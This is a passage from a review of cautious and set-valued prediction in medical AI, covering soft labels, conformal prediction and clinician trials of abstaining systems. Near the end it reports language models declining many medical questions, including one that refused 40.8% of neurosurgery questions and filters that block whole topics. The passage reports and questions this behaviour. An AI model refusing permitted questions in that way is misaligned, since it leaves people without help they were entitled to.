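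A later study casts some doubt on that. In *RaLMPH*, Hong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 698 colon tissue slides labelled by six pathologists and tested them on 684 others with a consensus diagnosis. With one type of neural network, a crowdsourcing method called GLAD was right on 70.8% of slides, against 66.5% for the majority vote, and with another type the two were about equal. But GLAD did badly when the researchers removed some of the pathologists, so the 2021 paper's caution was reasonable for very small panels.

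### Later tests of the idea

More recent studies have compared the labels without changing the classifier. Many use soft labels, which are the vote shares of the probabilistic reduction.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained the same neural network on everyday photographs in three ways. Its accuracy was 85.7% with majority labels, 86.9% with soft labels, and 87.0% with labels drawn at random from the votes before each pass through the data. The last method resembles the 2021 algorithm but trains a single model, so the gain can't come from using more classifiers.

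The effect on calibration was much bigger. The average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy was 0.07 with majority labels and 0.02 with either alternative. The smaller gap would make an abstaining classifier's thresholds more reliable.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, found similar results on three datasets of text and images. Soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on one dataset and made no significant difference on the other two. On all three, the classifier's probabilities matched the spread of human opinion more closely.

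The best medical evidence comes from *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025), which involved 54 pathologists and 1,015 tissue images. Three pathologists marked each image with detailed descriptions of the tissue, and they often disagreed. The researchers then trained programs to outline the same features and scored how well the outlines matched the three broad growth patterns doctors use to grade the cancer.

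On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a program trained on soft labels for the detailed descriptions scored 0.63, and one trained on majority labels scored 0.17. Programs trained directly on the broad patterns, where the pathologists mostly agreed, scored about the same with either kind of label. Part of the gap between 0.63 and 0.17 probably arose because the majority rule had to discard the 14% of tissue pixels for which no description had a clear majority.

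So keeping the votes seems to help most where disagreement is common, as Campagner and colleagues predicted. But *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that soft labels brought predictions closer to the raters on contested comments and moved them further away on unanimous ones. The classifiers also treated too many comments as contested, and were only slightly better than a simple word-count method at telling which ones were. A hospital that used such a classifier to find doubtful cases might send doctors many that are not doubtful.

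### The perspectivist proposal

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2023), by Cabitza, Campagner and Valerio Basile, turned the argument about labels into a general programme. Basile, of the University of Turin, works on language, where raters often disagree about whether a text is offensive. The three call their position perspectivism and distinguish two versions. In the weak version, researchers collect many opinions but may still combine them into one label, by discussion or vote. In the strong version, they keep all the labels when training or testing the classifier.

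By this definition, the 2021 experiments were strongly perspectivist in training but not in testing, where each case had a single correct answer.

They argue that a majority label may not represent any of the doctors very well. In an earlier study by Cabitza's group, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none of them agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images. The majority label could still be more accurate than any one radiologist if they made their mistakes on different images.

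Cabitza and colleagues also recommend that developers involve at least 12 raters for a yes-or-no question, or enough to make the majority more accurate than any individual. They advise developers to let raters choose several labels or none, ask them how confident they are, and publish the number of raters, their expertise and how far they agreed. Reporting these details takes little effort and would help even developers who use a majority vote. But Cabitza and colleagues accept that the cost of having 12 specialists label each case may be impractical in medicine.

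Language researchers have tested the strong version in a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements, which began in 2021. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes the third. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) explains that competitors had to predict either the spread of labels for a text or the label a particular person would choose.

Predicting what one person would say makes more sense when the question is whether a joke is offensive, where people can reasonably differ, than when it is whether a patient has a tumour. Two doctors may disagree because the image is ambiguous, but the patient either has cancer or does not, and a biopsy may later prove one of them wrong. The mistaken vote is still useful as a record of how hard the case was. Cabitza and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem. The votes alone aren't enough to do this, because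 a 3–2 split looks the same whether the two dissenters were careless or were the only ones to notice the tumour.

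## Error guarantees and tests with doctors, 2021 to 2026

If a cautious classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated, nothing limits how often the sets of classes it predicts leave out the right one. In 2021, Campagner, Cabitza, Berjano and Ciucci looked for such a limit by connecting three-way decisions with conformal prediction, which turns any classifier's scores into sets of classes with a chosen maximum error rate.

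### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction needs a strangeness score (technically, a nonconformity measure) for how badly a patient with a given label fits the past cases. A common choice is the gap between the classifier's highest score and its score for that label. For a new patient, the algorithm tries every possible label in turn and gives each one a p-value:

p-value = (number of past cases at least as strange + 1) / (number of past cases + 1)

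It then outputs every label whose p-value is above the chosen error rate.

Suppose there are 99 past cases and the chosen error rate is 5%. If the new patient comes from the same population, her case with its true label is equally likely to hold any rank when all 100 cases are ordered by strangeness. The algorithm leaves out her true label only if her case is among the five strangest, which happens to at most 5% of patients. This guarantee, called validity, also holds for a bad classifier, but its sets of labels are larger.

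The guarantee no longer holds if new patients differ from past ones, and a large prediction set is not a reliable warning of this. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* explains that researchers usually link set size to ambiguity in the case rather than to gaps in what the model has learned.

### Converting a three-way classifier and back

The 2021 conversion uses the classifier's loss as the strangeness score. The paper's example has three classes and four past cases. An error has a penalty of 1, and a set of two classes has a size penalty of 0.5, whether or not it contains the right class.

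| Past case | Right class | Classifier's set | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | {0, 2} | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | {0} | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | {1} | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | {1, 2} | 0.5 |

The classifier gives a new patient the set {0, 1}. The loss is 0.5 if the right class is 0 or 1, and 1.5 if it is 2. Three of the four past cases have a loss of at least 0.5, so classes 0 and 1 each have a p-value of (3 + 1)/5, or 4/5. No past case has a loss as high as 1.5, so class 2 has a p-value of 1/5.

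At a chosen error rate of at least 20% but below 80%, the conformal set is therefore {0, 1}, the same as the three-way set. Below 20% it contains all three classes, and from 80% upwards it is empty. When all errors are weighted equally, the conversion can produce only the original set, the set of all classes or the empty set, so it attaches an error rate to the classifier's set but doesn't find a better one.

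To convert back, the paper uses the lowest error rate that goes with each conformal set to calculate an upper limit on the expected loss. The limit is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.60, for {0, 1} and 1.00 for all three classes, so the method picks {0, 1}. (The paper uses a smaller size penalty at this step and gets 0.47 and 0.67.) A second version turns the p-values into a possibility distribution, converts that into probabilities and applies the usual loss, and it also picks {0, 1}.

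The round trip returns the original set if the classifier made few enough errors on past cases. This condition is easy to meet, since it would allow two errors in the four cases here. Under the paper's definition, a three-way classifier is also valid unless it was wrong about every past case. A valid classifier's error rate has a limit, but that limit could be 90%.

### Reading the error rate off the data

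The conformal guarantee applies to an error rate that someone fixes before seeing the patient. The 2021 paper instead finds the lowest rate at which the conformal set matches the classifier's set and treats it as a limit on the chance of error, which would be 20% in the example.

In a larger made-up example, a three-class classifier named a single class in 89 of 99 past cases and was wrong in 4 of them. In the other 10, it named two classes and missed the right one in 5. For a new patient with a two-class set, the excluded class would have a loss of 1.5. Only the five missed two-class sets have a loss that high, so the paper's method gives an error rate of (5 + 1)/100, or 6%, even though half of the two-class sets were wrong.

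A patient with a single-class answer gets a stated error rate of 10%, although only 4.5% of those answers were wrong. Patients whose class is less certain thus get a lower stated error rate. If the hospital had fixed the rate at 10% in advance, the guarantee would hold, because the classifier missed the right class in only 9 of the 99 cases. But it would hold only on average across all patients, so it would not guarantee an error rate of at most 10% for those with two-class sets.

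Statisticians have since worked out how to choose the error rate after seeing the data. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) replaces p-values with e-values, scores that average at most 1 for the true label, so a high e-value is evidence against a label. The algorithm drops a label if its e-value is at least 1 divided by the error rate, or 10 for an error rate of 10%.

The new guarantee scores each miss as 1 divided by the error rate stated for that patient, so a miss at a stated 10% scores 10 and a miss at a stated 50% scores 2. A set containing the right class scores 0. The expected score is at most 1, however the developer chooses the rates. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses this to fix the size of the set first, for example at no more than three diagnoses, and then find the error rate. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) gives each class the lowest rate at which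 the algorithm would exclude it, which resembles the possibility scores in the 2021 paper.

*Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) extends the method to patients from a different population by giving past cases unequal weights. Its proof assumes that the developer knows the true weights, which a hospital would have to estimate. With equal weights, a label's e-value is its strangeness divided by the average strangeness of all cases, including the new one. In the four-case example, class 2 has an e-value of 1.5/0.7, or about 2.1, so the error rate for {0, 1} is 47% rather than 20%.

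In the 99-case example, the rate for a two-class set rises from 6% to about 10%. That is still far below one half, because the e-value guarantee is also an average over patients. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) cites a proof by Koning that every p-value with this kind of after-the-fact guarantee is the inverse of an e-value, so repairing the 2021 method would require e-values in some form.

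In *Three-way Learnability* (2022), Campagner and Ciucci extended PAC learning, the standard theory of when a program can learn a nearly correct rule from examples, to classifiers that may abstain. The result is about what can be learned in principle and doesn't give an error rate for a patient.

### The comparison on twelve datasets

The 2021 paper also tested its methods on 12 public datasets, seven of them medical, using random forests and a nearest-neighbour classifier. An error cost 1, or 2 if the patient was ill. The researchers ranked six methods on each dataset by a score they called accuracy, defined as 1 minus the loss, and ranked the five cautious ones by coverage, which here falls from 1 to 0 as the sets grow. These are the average ranks, where 1 is best:

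| Method | Accuracy score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way with conformal correction | 1.83 | 3.46 |
| Three-way | 2.23 | 3.02 |
| Three-way with possibilistic correction | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| Standard conformal, cost-based | 4.01 | 4.75 |
| Standard conformal, possibilistic | 4.91 | 1.90 |
| Ordinary single answers | 5.29 | not ranked |

All three three-way methods did statistically significantly better than single answers, but not than one another. With random forests, the cost-based correction changed almost nothing, as the theory predicts for accurate classifiers. With nearest neighbours, it sometimes made the sets much larger. On a dataset of shellfish ages with 27 classes, the score rose from 0.74 to 0.91 while the average set grew from about 7 classes to about 11.

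The scoring measure favours the three-way methods because it is the loss they are built to minimise. The published scores are also inconsistent with the measure's stated size penalty. On the hepatitis C data, the forest's score rose from 0.56 with single answers to 0.86 with three-way sets, which contained about 2.7 of the 4 classes on average. Under that penalty, sets that large could score at most 0.58, even if they always contained the right class.

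The scores may therefore leave out the size penalty. If they measure only how often the set contains the right class, naming 2.7 classes at random would score about 0.67, and larger sets would have an automatic advantage. The experiments also never compared the error rates calculated from the data with how often the sets were wrong, which was the point of the theory.

### The spine study

The same paper includes a small medical study. Two senior surgeons classified the spines of 120 patients as normal or as one of six kinds of curvature. They agreed on 68.3% of the patients, although they used a classification they had published together. The researchers trained a three-way random forest on both surgeons' labels and 14 measured angles. A co-author who is a spine surgeon then compared single and set-valued answers for 15 patients, rating the usefulness of each from 1 to 5.

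The sets averaged 4.13 and the single answers 3.80, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.55). The individual ratings are more informative:

| | Patients | Rating of single answer | Rating of set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer matched a surgeon's label | 9 | 4.22 | 4.11 |
| Single answer matched neither | 6 | 3.17 | 4.17 |
| All | 15 | 3.80 | 4.13 |

The sets contained a surgeon's label for all 15 patients and named 2.3 classes on average. They seem to have helped most when the single answer was wrong. But the rater gave the top rating to two of the six single answers that matched neither surgeon, so he or she did not equate usefulness with accuracy. The rater gave the lowest rating for any set, 2, to the only one with four classes.

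From this, the four researchers concluded that real-world decision support "should always leverage some form of cautious prediction". One co-author's ratings of 15 cases are too little evidence for "always". Nobody in the study used the sets to make a diagnosis, so the study could not show whether they improve decisions.

### Trials with people who use the advice

Cabitza and Campagner later helped run a better test, reported in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025). The study divided 62 cardiologists into two groups. One group received single answers as advice on heart tracings, and the other received sets of possible answers. It was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which people simulate some or all of the system. Cardiologists with the sets were more accurate, especially on complex cases, where Cohen's *d* was 0.53. If accuracy follows a bell curve,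 the average cardiologist with sets did better on those cases than about 70% of those with single answers.

The benefit was also clear among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience (*d* = 0.67). This result is the best evidence so far for the group's proposal, because practising specialists made the diagnoses. It does not show whether a single answer with a well-calibrated probability would have worked as well.

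*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that this comparison matters because a calibrated probability has a clear use in a decision, while the best way to use a conformal set is "underdefined". A doctor who sees the set "pneumonia or heart failure" doesn't know which is more likely, or by how much.

Studies outside medicine have compared conformal prediction sets with fixed-length lists. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered randomised trial, found that people were more accurate with the sets than with fixed-length lists that had the same guaranteed error rate. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) found that, on ordinary images, people did worse with the sets than with a fixed number of top suggestions. The sets helped only on images unlike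 those the model was trained on.

*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* reports that prediction sets helped experts but could become too large to be useful.

The largest of these trials with clinicians tested plain abstention. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to decide how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure described in written cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination or none. The clinicians first worked through three cases without AI. The researchers then randomised them to see either all of the AI's predictions or only some of them, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest.

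The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so the system abstained almost exactly where it was wrong. These are the results for those conditions:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without the condition | Left untreated with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI shows its mostly wrong prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI abstains | 55% | 41% | 42% |

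Abstention removed the extra needless treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Every clinician in that group had confirmed that an abstention did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, but Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it as a "no", or that the displayed predictions drew attention away from the hidden one. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

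When the system abstained, doctors in the trial were more likely to undertreat than they were without AI. This shift is dangerous because undertreating respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it. It also undermines an assumption developers often make when estimating the benefit of abstention, that doctors decide as they would have without AI whenever the system abstains.

The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness or practice may explain part of the difference from the baseline. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, although the rise in missed treatments was. The clinicians also had to decide from a fixed case file and could not order the further tests that Campagner hopes an uncertain answer will prompt.

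### Abstention in medical language models

Doctors and patients now also ask medical questions of large language models, which can answer in free text and have no built-in list of classes. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on multiple-choice medical questions. They used another model to remove essential details from some questions, and added an option to abstain.

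Human annotators judged abstaining appropriate for 77.55% of the altered questions they checked, but the model abstained on only 13.16% of the questions where it was appropriate. When the model did abstain, the annotators agreed 71.43% of the time. Machcha and colleagues take this as a sign that it rarely abstains without need, but random abstentions would have been appropriate about 78% of the time. The percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, with 7 abstentions of which 5 were appropriate, so they are only a rough guide. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1, are also well behind those of late 2026.

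Offering an abstain option raised the models' uncertainty more than removing essential information did. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. The researchers also used conformal prediction to turn the models' answer probabilities into sets of possible answers, and accuracy was generally lower when these sets were larger. A developer could therefore have the system abstain when the set is large, even if the model picks an answer.

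In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between internal signals and answers in ten small open models tested on general questions. The models' internal scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, but still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. A simple program trained on the relevant internal activity made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often.

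More abstention is not always better. In a test on fluid therapy around surgery, *Augmenting large language models with clinical knowledge graph* found that adding a "Don't Know" option raised abstentions from 2.68% to 20.01%. The study treats this as greater honesty, but a model that answered "don't know" to every question would score best on that measure. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* cites a test of 250 neurosurgery questions in which one model declined 40.8% and another attempted them all. It also describes filters that block whole topics for safety reasons, so a refusal may be unrelated to medical uncertainty.

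Yao's cost rule can be applied to language models if a developer can get usable probabilities from them. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) does this for robots that must carry out an instruction, ask a question or refuse. The system combines ten sampled answers with graded ratings of risk and ambiguity, then calibrates the result. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is unsafe, the robot acts only when the probability that the instruction is safe exceeds 18/19, about 95%.

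On household instructions, the average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a direct prompt, a prompt that stated the costs, and an unguarded robot. The ten answers alone were not enough because they were often unanimous and so didn't show how much doubt remained. For two of six model configurations, a rule based only on these answers never carried out a clear instruction.
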